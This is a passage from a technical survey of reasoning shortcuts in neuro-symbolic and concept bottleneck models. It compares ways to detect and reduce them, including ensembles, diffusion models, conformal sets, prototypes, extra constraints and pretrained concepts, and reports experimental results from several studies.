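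Agreement between models doesn't rule out a shortcut, because training can favour the same one every time. In the earlier experiment with the sums 0 + 1, 0 + 2 and 1 + 3, only one wrong reading fits, and none of the 30 runs found the correct digits. Any models that learned that reading would have agreed with one another. Disagreement can also mislead, because models make ordinary errors. If two models differ on only a few smudged 4s, that is weak evidence that they learned different meanings, but if they differ on nearly every 4, they probably did.

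One way to measure disagreement is to average the models' concept probabilities and compute the entropy of the average, which is zero if all the models are certain of the same value. This entropy also rises when each model is unsure on its own, so Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) subtract the average entropy of the individual models in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*. If half the models are certain that a concept is present and half that it is absent, the entropy of the average is 1 bit and the disagreement is also 1 bit. If every model gives a probability of 50%, the entropy of the average is still 1 bit, but the disagreement is zero. The 20 XOR models, if fully certain, would have 0.99 bits of disagreement about every digit.

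To find out which concept makes a decision uncertain, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez fix a concept at its average across the models and measure how much less the models disagree about the label.

### Swapping detectors between models

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also test whether the parts of bottleneck models are interchangeable. They train several models independently, then connect one model's concept detector (its concept extractor) to another's classification head (its inference layer). If the concepts mean the same thing in both models, accuracy should hardly change. If a detector's scores contain hidden information about the label, a head trained with another detector will probably make more errors on those scores. Measuring the loss of accuracy, which they call the *swap drop*, requires only labels.

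Five models of each kind were trained on the bird photographs with annotations for all 112 concepts. Swapping caused a drop of 0.49 percentage points with ordinary joint training, 0.84 points when each detector trained with five heads at once, and 0.64 points when a penalty also discouraged the heads from relying on unreliable concepts. Detectors from different runs matched on 95.7% of their yes-or-no outputs.

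Small drops are unsurprising here, because all the detectors learned from the same annotations. Small drops also don't show that a detector uses the right part of the bird. The patch-based bird model in the audit by Saralajew and colleagues often inferred wing colour from the head, and two detectors that both did this could be swapped without loss.

The test was more revealing on synthetic images of a single coloured shape, with ten concepts for shape, colour, size and position and five classes per task. The researchers reduced the weight of the concept loss from 1 to 0.1 and then to 0.01. As the weight fell, the models kept nearly perfect accuracy with their own heads, but swapped accuracy and agreement with the true concepts dropped to chance. Training with the penalty roughly doubled swapped accuracy here. Chance is 20% with five equally common classes, so a doubled score would still be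 far below the models' accuracy with their own heads.

A large swap drop is a warning, but it doesn't identify the fault. Two models that had each learned all ten concepts but assigned them to outputs in a different order would also fail the test, and renaming the outputs would fix the mismatch.

### Two bits that a model can't tell apart

If the training data don't determine a concept, the model can at least be uncertain about it. A *shortcut-aware model* is uncertain about all such concepts and confident about the rest. In the driving example, it would be uncertain whether it saw a pedestrian or a red light, but confident about green lights if the data determined them.

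Most neuro-symbolic predictors can't do this, as the XOR task shows. Suppose the image shows a 1 followed by a 0, so the label is 1. The correct reading is (1, 0), but a model that flips both bits reads (0, 1). Both readings fit the labels equally well, so a shortcut-aware model should give each a probability of 0.5 and give (0, 0) and (1, 1) a probability of 0.

DeepProbLog and similar systems usually predict each concept independently, because this makes the sum over concept vectors much faster to compute. Such a model has only two numbers to set, the probability a that the first bit is 1 and the probability b that the second bit is 1. To be undecided about both bits it must set a = b = 0.5, which gives

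| Pair | Shortcut-aware model | Independent model | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

The independent model now gives the correct label a probability of only 0.5. The probability of the wrong label is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), which is zero only if one of a and b is 1 and the other is 0. Training on labels therefore pushes an independent model to be certain of one reading, whether or not that reading is correct, as happened in all 20 runs.

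More generally, an independent model can be uncertain about concepts and still be certain of the correct label only if every combination of the concept values it gives nonzero probability leads to that label. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that, because of this condition, independent models can rarely represent a mixture of shortcuts. Faronius and Dos Martires had doubted that the independence assumption causes trouble in typical tasks. Van Krieken and colleagues reply that the task behind those doubts had no shortcuts, so the problem couldn't have appeared there.

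Flexible models also tend to become certain during ordinary training, so removing the assumption is not enough. In a second XOR experiment, van Krieken and colleagues used a single network that took both images as input and had four outputs, one for each pair. They also replaced the usual objective with a loss that is lowest when the model divides its probability equally among all pairs consistent with the label. The network learned to assign a probability of 0.5 to each of the two consistent pairs and still predicted the labels correctly.

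The new loss suits XOR but would preserve too much uncertainty elsewhere. For a digit sum of 3, it favors equal probabilities on (0, 3), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 0), even if the data contain all pairs and a shared extractor could have determined both digits.

### Ensembles and diffusion models

Two methods produce this kind of uncertainty without listing the consistent pairs in the loss. The 2024 method *bears* trains an ensemble of ordinary extractors and averages their predictions. As Marconato and colleagues describe it, one term in the loss encourages different shortcuts across members, and another spreads their predictions over the concepts. If half the members predict (1, 0) and half predict (0, 1), the average gives each pair a probability of 0.5, although every member treats the bits as independent. When the labels determine a concept, the members' predictions have to match, so the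 average stays confident. Ensembles of five to ten members were enough in practice.

*NeSyDM* needs only one discrete diffusion model. It starts with all concepts hidden and reveals them in steps, taking into account those already revealed. In the XOR example, it can choose the first bit at random and then set the second to the opposite. Within a step it still treats concepts as independent, so it can reuse the fast computations of older systems. According to the overview by Marconato and colleagues, NeSyDM equals or beats bears in calibration and in concept accuracy on data unlike the training set.

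In *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026) compared both methods with one of their own on a small task. The input is one handwritten digit from 0 to 5, and the label gives only the digit's group: 0 alone, 1 or 2, or 3 to 5. The label therefore identifies the digit only when it is 0.

Their method, *orbit-averaging*, starts from an ordinary trained model and averages its predictions over all renamings that the rule permits. If the rule permits swapping the digits 1 and 2, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, each ends up with 0.5 and their total stays 1. In the table, the calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Results are averages over 20 runs, or over four ensembles for bears.

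| Method | Training epochs | Label accuracy | Error on 0 | Error on 1–5 | Entropy on 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 4 | 0.996 | 0.002 | 0.588 | 0.05 |
| Orbit-averaging | 4 | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.013 | 0.94 |
| Equal-division loss of van Krieken and colleagues | 4 | 0.995 | 0.004 | 0.054 | 0.94 |
| NeSyDM | 4 | 0.993 | 0.008 | 0.049 | 0.96 |
| NeSyDM, longer training | 40 | 0.997 | 0.002 | 0.021 | 0.93 |
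| bears, five members | 20 | 0.997 | 0.007 | 0.102 | 0.91 |
| bears, stronger diversity term | 20 | 0.678 | 0.656 | 0.185 | 1.65 |

The ordinary model's error of 0.588 is close to what guessing would produce. A model that picked a digit at random from the right group would be correct for 40% of the digits 1 to 5, and if it was nearly certain each time, its confidence would exceed its accuracy by about 0.6. A model that divided its probability equally within each group would have an average entropy of 0.94, and most of the other methods come close to that. The stronger version of bears exceeds it. Its diversity term also makes the members disagree on the digit 0, which the labels had already determined, and its label accuracy collapses.

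The comparison favours orbit-averaging, because Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf gave it the exact set of permitted renamings, whereas bears and NeSyDM used the rule only to compute label probabilities. The task also has only one concept, so it doesn't test whether a method can represent dependence between concepts, which is the main reason for using NeSyDM. On a second task, based on XOR, NeSyDM failed completely in two of 20 runs.

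Orbit-averaging works only for ambiguities that come from the rule itself, but the ambiguity in the even–odd task comes from combinations missing from the training data. The complete exchange preserves every training sum but not every possible sum. For example, it turns 7 + 5 = 12 into 2 + 0 = 2, so averaging over it could change the labels predicted by a model that classifies 4 and 8 as 7 and 5.

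People can use this kind of uncertainty to decide which outputs to distrust and which concepts to annotate first, but it does not make the concepts less ambiguous.

### Sets of possible concepts

Users may find probabilities hard to interpret. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with sets such as "this digit is a 4 or a 9". Its method, COCOCO, uses *conformal prediction*, which turns the scores of any trained model into sets with a guaranteed error rate.

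The procedure needs some images with known concepts for calibration, not training. For each of them, it computes 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true value. It then chooses a threshold that about 90% of these scores don't exceed, with a small correction for the number of images. For a new image, it forms a set of all values whose scores are at or below the threshold. If new images come from the same source as the calibration images, the set contains the true value at least 90% of the time, however poor the model's probabilities are.

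A model that has learned a shortcut is confidently wrong on many calibration images. The threshold then rises almost to 1 and the sets become very large, which is a sign that the concept is unreliable. But the guarantee only holds on average over all images. If the model misreads only 4s, and 4s make up 5% of the data, the sets can omit the true value for every 4 and still meet the 90% target.

COCOCO builds one set for the concepts and another for the label, then removes whatever is logically inconsistent. Suppose the left digit is 3 or 5, the right digit is 4, and the sum is 7 or 8. COCOCO removes the pair (5, 4) because 9 isn't among the possible sums, and removes 8 because no remaining pair produces it. This leaves (3, 4) and 7. One round of removal is always enough. If the rule is correct and both sets contain the truth, COCOCO never removes the truth, so the probability of losing the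 true concepts or the true label is at most the sum of the two error rates.

The sets become less useful as the number of concepts grows. To cover all 21 driving concepts together with 90% probability, the basic version needs 99.5% coverage for each one. Higher coverage generally means larger sets, and for a yes-or-no concept the only larger set is "present or absent", which excludes nothing. Bortolotti and colleagues also offer a version based on *e-values*, a different measure of statistical evidence. This version avoids dividing the error rate among the concepts and lets users limit the size of the sets.

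COCOCO still needs concept labels, but each concept can have its own calibration images, so nobody has to annotate all 21 concepts in the same image.

### Concept collapse and its blind spot

A simpler warning sign is concept collapse, the share of available concept values that a model never outputs. Marconato and colleagues list it among the metrics that require concept annotations because researchers compute it from a table of true and predicted values. But the number of values in use depends only on the model's outputs. For digits, all ten values are known to occur, so the predictions are enough to measure collapse. For driving scenes, researchers also need to know which of the two million concept vectors appear in the test images.

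The metric counts a value as used even if the model outputs it for just one image. A few stray errors can therefore hide a collapse that affects nearly every image.

Collapse also fails to detect swaps, because a model that exchanges two values still uses both. Bortolotti and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on the XOR of four bits, with a separate network for each bit. The model reached a label accuracy of 0.99 but a concept accuracy of 0.51, with a collapse of only 0.01. Eight readings preserve the labels in this task, and six of them flip exactly two of the four bits. The concept accuracy was close to one half and varied little between the five runs, so most of them had probably learned one of those six. On the pattern task, logic tensor networks had no collapse but a concept F1 of 0.35.

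### Renaming concepts after training

Some researchers let a model learn concepts without specifying them in advance, then name them by comparing the model's outputs with a few annotated images. Marconato and colleagues point out that this works only if the model has learned the true concepts up to their order and a one-to-one recoding of each concept's values.

In the even–odd task, for example, a model that has learned the complete exchange outputs 9 for every 4 and 4 for every 9, and swaps the digits in the other four pairs too. One correctly annotated image of each digit is enough to build a translation table. The renamed digits are then all correct and work with the ordinary rule for addition, even for pairs of digits that never occurred in training.

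The reading that uses only three values is different because it gives the same output for different digits, such as 7 for both 4 and 9. A translation table can give each output only one name, so it can get at most three of the ten digits right. More annotations don't raise this limit, because the output doesn't distinguish a 4 from a 9.

A model can also mix concepts without merging them. In an earlier example, a bottleneck model's first output detects pedestrians and its second detects scenes with either a pedestrian or a red light, but not both. Renaming the second output can't turn it into "red light", but a table that translates both outputs together can recover that concept, because all four possible scenes still have different codes. The table needs one row for every combination of concepts, so it is practical for two concepts but not for 21.

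## Experiments that add a small amount of information about the concepts

When correct labels leave several readings of the concepts open, a small amount of extra information can be enough to decide between them. In the task that keeps even and odd digits apart, 36 readings fit every sum, but knowing how to read 4 and 9 is enough to work out the rest. A network given this information may still not learn the other digits. In the 2023 experiments, all three methods failed when only 4 and 9 were annotated. Researchers have since tried labelled examples of every concept, changes to the objective or the rule, and concepts supplied by pretrained models.

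### One labelled image per concept

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia tie each concept to a *prototype*, an average of a few labelled examples. Their method works as follows:

1. People label at least one image for each concept value, for example one image of each digit.
2. A neural network turns every image into a list of numbers, z, called its *embedding*. The prototype m_c of a value c is the average embedding of its labelled images.
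3. For a new image, values with closer prototypes get more probability: p(c | x) = exp(−‖z − m_c‖²) / Σ_k exp(−‖z − m_k‖²).
4. The rule computes the label from these probabilities as usual. Training adjusts the network to predict the labels and to classify the labelled images correctly, and it recomputes the prototypes as the embeddings change.

If the images show a 4 and an 8, the label is 12, but a model could also reach 12 by reading them as 9 and 3. Suppose the first image has a squared distance of 1 from the prototype of 4 and 3 from the prototype of 9, and the other prototypes are far away. The model then gives 4 a probability of 0.88 and 9 a probability of 0.12, because the image looks more like the labelled 4.

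Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that each value's pull on the embedding is proportional to the probability the value already has, so training mostly strengthens readings that resemble the labelled examples. An ordinary softmax layer has an update of the same form, although they present this as a difference from standard networks. Since ‖z − m_c‖² = ‖z‖² − 2m_c·z + ‖m_c‖², and ‖z‖² is the same for every value, the prototypes act as the weights of a linear output layer. The difference is that ordinary weights start out random and can attach any name to any group of images, while prototypes stay tied to images that people have named.

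The experiments used ten labelled images for the even–odd task and nine for the pattern task (Kand-Logic), one for each pairing of shape and colour. For comparison, the researchers pretrained ordinary networks on the same images plus more than 150 altered copies. The table gives F1 scores for the concepts.

| Method | Even–odd: labels only | Pretraining | Prototypes | Patterns: labels only | Pretraining | Prototypes |
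|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Semantic loss | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Logic tensor networks | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With prototypes, DeepProbLog's concept score rose from 4% to 96% on digits and from 25% to 94% on patterns. Pretraining did nearly as well on patterns, so most of the gain there came from the labelled images. On digits, where handwriting varies much more than the look of a red square, pretraining did worse and its results differed widely between runs.

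Annotating digits of every value mattered more than annotating many digits. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia annotated every 4 and every 9 in the training set, without prototypes, no method scored above 0.22. If the 16 training pairs are equally common, they annotated about 3,360 digits this way, compared with ten for the prototypes.

If a value has no labelled image, the method places its prototype at a random point around the average of the known prototypes. This works much less well. On the pattern task, DeepProbLog's score fell from 0.94 to 0.65 with one value unlabelled and to 0.42 with two.

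### The clustering assumption

Andolfi and Giunchiglia also prove that annotating a few images can remove as many deterministic shortcuts as annotating every image that contains the same concept values. The proof assumes that the embeddings form clean clusters, meaning that two images are closest to the same prototype exactly when they show the same value.

The theorem's conclusion follows almost directly from this assumption. With one labelled image per value, each prototype is the embedding of its labelled image, so that image is closest to its own prototype. By assumption, all other images of the same value are also closest to that prototype, so the model classifies every image correctly. This argument uses neither the rule nor the task labels. The theorem therefore shows that one labelled image is enough to tell which value a cluster represents, but not that training will produce the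 clusters. The digit experiments are evidence that training often does produce them when each value has a recognisable look.

Driving scenes are harder. With 126 annotated images, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 only from 0.08 to 0.16, and the standard deviations between runs (0.13 and 0.15) were larger than this gain. Andolfi and Giunchiglia show two frames of pedestrians crossing in front of the car. Annotators marked the pedestrians in one frame, where they were the only reason to stop, but not in the other, where the light was also red. Images that look alike can therefore have different concept labels, which makes it hard to form clean clusters.

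### Soft grounding with prototypes

The prototype method still needs a loss function written for each task's rule. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López and colleagues, September 2026) replaces that loss function with a list of concept combinations that obey the rule, which a program generates before training. For each training example, the method keeps several combinations that fit the label, weights them by how well they match the prototypes, and trains the network towards the weighted average. It occasionally proposes a different combination, and is more likely to accept it if that combination matches the images better.

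In the example with 4 and 8, suppose the prototypes give the second image a probability of 0.8 of being an 8 and 0.2 of being a 3. The combination (4, 8) then scores 0.88 × 0.8 = 0.70, and (9, 3) scores 0.12 × 0.2 = 0.02. If these are the only two candidates, the rule raises the probability that the first image is a 4 from 0.88 to about 0.97, which becomes the training target.

With one labelled image per digit, digit accuracy on the even–odd task was 96%, compared with 27% for an older version that searched the same combinations without prototypes. The researchers also tested both versions on 4 × 4 Sudoku boards of handwritten digits, labelled only as valid or invalid. The older version classified 76% of the boards correctly but only 32% of the digits. The version with prototypes classified 90% of the boards and 99% of the digits correctly.

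The new method and the earlier prototype method performed about equally well on Sudoku and patterns. On even–odd digits, the earlier method with the semantic loss reached only 85% in this comparison, with a standard deviation of 17 points, because some runs still learned shortcuts despite having one labelled image per concept. Andolfi and Giunchiglia had reported 98% for the same combination.

Galván-López and colleagues then removed parts of their method on the Sudoku task. They describe removing the prototypes as the most damaging change, but in their results, keeping only one candidate combination did more harm.

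| Version | Digit accuracy | F1 for valid and invalid boards |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 98.6% | 88.5% |
| Without prototypes | 90.0% | 32.0% |
| One candidate combination | 73.0% | 2.7% |
| No search for new combinations | 98.5% | 87.3% |

The board score falls so steeply because a board has 16 digits. If errors are independent, a network that reads 90% of digits correctly gets a whole board right only about 18% of the time.

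The method still requires someone to generate a representative list of combinations for each task. Galván-López and colleagues leave real driving scenes to future work.

### One percent of the concept labels

The number of labels needed also depends on the concept. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe, 2026) uses rendered scenes with up to ten objects. Its network first divides a scene into *slots*, ideally one per object, and reserves separate parts of each slot's code for size, material, shape and colour. It learns by reconstructing all 70,000 images and predicting the concepts for a small share of them. This stage uses no task labels, so the experiment measures how many annotations are needed to recognise the concepts, not how much a rule can contribute.

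| Images with concept labels | Size | Material | Shape | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 33% | 13% |
| 1% (700 images) | 88% | 84% | 71% | 22% |
| 5% | 96% | 90% | 81% | 44% |
| 15% | 97% | 94% | 84% | 79% |
| 100% | 99% | 97% | 93% | 91% |

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that networks learn structural properties readily and need more data for surface properties. But material is also a surface property, and 1% of the labels was enough for 84% accuracy on it. Another possible reason that colour needs more data is that these scenes have eight colours but only two sizes, two materials and three shapes, so each colour has fewer labelled examples.

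The researchers then gave the predicted concepts to Popper, a program that searches for logical rules. With 1% of the labels, Popper found the rule "contains a yellow sphere". A rule about a large blue sphere and a small yellow one required about 25%, and a rule about a blue sphere in front of a yellow cube required 75%. Even with the right rule, the complete system has to rely on the network's predicted concepts, which are often wrong. With 1% of the labels, the network would misjudge most colours, and therefore many yellow spheres.

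### Asking people about the most uncertain concepts

*Active learning* reduces the number of annotations needed by choosing which ones to request. The model makes predictions for unannotated images, people supply the true concepts where those predictions are least certain, and training continues with the new annotations.

This only helps if the uncertainty points to the right concepts. A DeepProbLog model that has learned a shortcut usually predicts the wrong concepts with high confidence, so the image it is least certain about may just be a smudged digit. Marconato and colleagues report that choosing questions using the uncertainty estimates from bears, the ensemble method, reduces the number of concepts people need to annotate. Estimates from the diffusion model NeSyDM can be used in the same way.

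In the XOR task, some models predict both bits correctly and others flip both, so annotating a single bit shows which models are right. But if all the models have learned the same shortcut, they agree on the concept they get wrong, and the method has no basis for selecting it for annotation.

### Changes to the objective

Other additions require no concept annotations. The table summarises which shortcuts they can remove.

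| Addition | What it can remove | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | readings that merge different concept values | one-to-one exchanges of names |
| Contrastive learning | many mergers, without a guarantee | one-to-one exchanges of names |
| Entropy term | collapse onto a few values, without a guarantee | exchanges, and wrong groupings that use every value |
| Smoothing | confident wrong readings | mixtures of readings that imply the same label |
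| Extra constraints | readings that violate them on the training data | readings that satisfy them, even trivially |

Of the first four, only reconstruction has been proved to reduce the number of deterministic shortcuts. It is practical for digits because the images contain little else to reconstruct. Marconato and colleagues point out that in a street scene, the network would first have to separate the pedestrian from the background, which may require another kind of annotation, such as outlines or boxes around the objects.

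Contrastive learning is easier to train, but engineers have to choose the altered copies carefully. A small rotation preserves a digit, but turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9. The standard version treats every other image in a training batch as a mismatch. In a batch of 64 images of ten equally common digits, each image has about six others that show the same digit, and the method pushes these apart too. On the odd-sum task, contrastive learning reduced collapse without improving the concepts.

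Smoothing prevents the model from being certain about its concepts. Yang and colleagues proved that this lowers the concept risk, partly because it limits the loss from a confident mistake. If each of the four driving vectors must have a probability of at least 0.05, the concept loss can't exceed −log 0.05, or about 3.0. Without smoothing, it can be arbitrarily large. But a model that assigns 0.05 to "pedestrian only" and 0.85 to "red light only" when shown a lone pedestrian still gets the scene wrong. The minimum also applies to the vector for a clear road, so the model can never be more than 95% certain that it should stop. Smoothing also works against concept annotations and reconstruction, because both push the model toward confident concept predictions.

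Abductive learning normally trains the network on the consistent vector closest to its current prediction. Yang and colleagues found that shortcuts are less likely when the distance measure treats all consistent vectors as equally close. The network's current prediction then no longer determines the target, which may keep early mistakes from reinforcing themselves. The target may still not be the true vector.

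### Extra constraints and how models evade them

Engineers can also add knowledge to the rule, such as the fact that a red and a green light can't both be on. A model that outputs "red light" for every pedestrian then violates the constraint whenever a pedestrian crosses in front of a green light, if it also recognises the green light. But if the decision to stop doesn't depend on the green-light output, the model can satisfy the constraint by never reporting a green light. This remedy isn't available in arithmetic tasks because, as Marconato and colleagues note, adding to the rule of addition would change what addition means.

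In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) tested for this kind of evasion. They labelled images of every digit except 6 and added one constraint: if an image looks like a 9 when rotated 180 degrees, it is a 6. A model can satisfy this constraint without learning to recognise 6s if it never classifies a rotated image as a 9. DeepProbLog, NeurASP, the semantic loss and a variational method recognised none of the 6s, and logic tensor networks recognised 8%. Each of the five classified at least 94% of the rotated 6s as something other than a 9.

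Takemura and Inoue's method, which encodes the rules as a matrix, recognised 92% of the 6s. DeepStochLog, an older system based on probabilistic grammars, recognised 98%. On a second collection of handwriting, the two methods recognised 42% and 57% respectively.

Takemura and Inoue attribute their result to the matrix encoding forcing the network to commit to a digit, but their formula suggests a different explanation. Let p₉ be the probability that the turned image is a 9 and p₆ the probability that the original is a 6. The matrix encoding measures the violation as max(0, p₉ − p₆), which a model can still reduce to zero by lowering p₉. But while there is a violation, raising p₆ reduces it exactly as much as lowering p₉. With ordinary probabilities, the violation is p₉(1 − p₆). If p₉ is 0.6 and p₆ is 0, a small decrease in p₉ reduces this violation more than an equal increase in p₆, and raising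 p₆ helps less as p₉ falls.

The experiment also gave the models information beyond the constraint. The unlabelled images the constraint applied to were all 6s, so someone had already sorted them.

### More training sums

In a second experiment, Takemura and Inoue started with the four sums discussed earlier for the digits 0 to 4 (0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4). Both wrong readings that fit these sums get every 2, 3 and 4 wrong. The researchers then added more sums. The table gives digit accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs.

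| Sums added | Readings that fit | Matrix method | NeurASP | Logic tensor networks | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 19.1 | 0.2 |
| 0 + 2 | 1 | 68.3 | 97.4 | 19.1 | 0.2 |
| 0 + 2, 0 + 3 | 1 | 80.1 | 91.7 | 19.1 | 0.2 |
| 0 + 2, 0 + 4 | 1 | 81.8 | 99.4 | 19.1 | 0.2 |
| all three | 1 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 19.1 | 0.2 |

In the standard test set, 0s and 1s make up 41% of the digits from 0 to 4, so a model that has learned one of the two shortcuts scores 41.1%. The average score suggests that nearly every run learned one. Logic tensor networks scored 19.1%, which matches the share of 0s.

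Adding the sum 0 + 2 makes the correct reading unique. The first sum determines 0, so the new sum determines 2, which determines 3 and 4. The matrix method still reached only 68%, and it needed two more sums, which were logically redundant, to learn all the digits. DeepProbLog's scores in the lower rows must come from failed training rather than a shortcut, because with one shared network no wrong reading fits those sums.

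In the paper's worked example, the rule for a sum of 5 requires the first digit to be 2 and the second to be 3. Addition alone doesn't require this, since 1 + 4 is also 5. If all the rules were like this, each label would determine both digits, and even the first four sums would rule out every reading except the correct one. So either the models didn't satisfy these rules or the experiment used looser ones.

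### Concepts from pretrained models

Models pretrained on large collections of images and captions may already distinguish the concepts that a small task leaves ambiguous. To match "a red cube" and "a blue cube" to the right pictures, a network has to tell the colours apart, and other captions require it to tell cubes from spheres. Marconato and colleagues argue that pretraining therefore probably combines concept annotations with training on many tasks that share concepts, both of which are known remedies. They think such models could plausibly supply good concepts in some domains.

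Several kinds of concept bottleneck model already use pretrained models in place of human annotators. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) examined the concepts these models learn and found that annotations from vision-language models can differ considerably from those of experts, depending on the task. Concept accuracy was also only weakly related to the paper's other measures of concept quality, so checking accuracy alone can be misleading.

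*Concepts Worth Having* (2026) compares three such models with human annotation on 3D Shapes, the rendered objects used in earlier experiments. The disentanglement score has a maximum of 1.

| Model | Source of concepts | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck model | people, full annotation | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary bottleneck model | people, 0.71% of annotations | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
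| LF-CBM | pretrained models | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| LaBo | pretrained models | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| VLG-CBM | pretrained models | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.24 |

LF-CBM predicted the labels better than the model with few human annotations, but its concepts were much worse. This happened even though the attributes in these images are simple colours, sizes and shapes, which broad pretraining should separate most easily. Choosing between the two by label score would therefore select the model with worse concepts.

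The paper's own method combines representations from a vision-language model with a small amount of human annotation. For bird species and celebrity photographs, it predicted labels better than even a fully annotated bottleneck model. According to the paper, the human annotations also improved the accuracy and calibration of the concepts, but their effect on disentanglement depended on the pretrained network and the dataset.

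Tiwari and colleagues also tested pretraining with few labels, on photographs of skin lesions. With 1% of the concept labels, the pretrained network DINOv2 reached a diagnostic accuracy of 82% on the collection it was trained on, compared with 66% for their slot-based model. On a different collection, the slot-based model reached 75% and DINOv2 69%. They emphasise the second result, but DINOv2 outperformed the slot-based model on the new collection at every higher level of supervision they tried.

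The overview by Marconato and colleagues describes two further studies that found problems high answer accuracy can hide. Wüst and colleagues (2025) showed that pretrained models can fail to identify even some basic visual concepts. Stein and colleagues (2025) asked language models to solve tasks by writing down symbols for the input and a program that computes the answer from them. The models sometimes invented symbols that didn't match the input and still achieved high accuracy. For instance, a model shown a 5 and a 2 could write down 3 and 4, add them and correctly answer that the sum is odd. Stein and colleagues call these errors *symbol hallucinations*. They resemble reasoning shortcuts, but an ambiguous rule can't be the cause, because nobody fixed the rule in advance.

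The strongest models of late 2026 may do better than these results suggest. The three 2025 studies predate those models, and LF-CBM and LaBo take their concept scores from CLIP, a 2021 model. However, a vision-language model tested on the rsbench driving scenes in 2026 still had a concept accuracy of 0% before further training.

Better vision would probably correct many mistakes about colours and shapes, but it wouldn't settle what a concept name is supposed to mean, such as whether "pedestrian" includes people who don't force the car to stop.

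### Cost and reliability

Labelled examples have worked best so far, and they take little labelling effort when each concept has a distinctive look. Ten images were usually enough for the even–odd task. The effort increases with the number of concepts and with how much their appearance varies. The 126 driving images required 126 × 21 = 2,646 yes-or-no annotations, and the concepts were still poor.

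Changing the objective reduces annotation but takes engineering work, such as adding a second network for reconstruction or balancing several loss terms. The benefit is hard to predict unless a shortcut count shows beforehand that only the correct reading will remain. Adding a second label can rule out the other readings, as in the experiment with sums and products, but someone has to find a suitable label and collect it.

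Pretrained models can annotate thousands of images cheaply. Their random errors may partly cancel out in training, but the new model will learn any consistent confusion between two concepts. Finding such a confusion requires some human annotations. If people check 200 images and find that the pretrained model is wrong about a concept in ten of them, its error rate on that concept is probably between 2% and 8%. The 200 human annotations could also be used for training.

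None of these approaches has yet solved the real driving task. Marconato and colleagues compared concept supervision, prototypes, abductive learning and the entropy term on it, and none prevented all the shortcuts.
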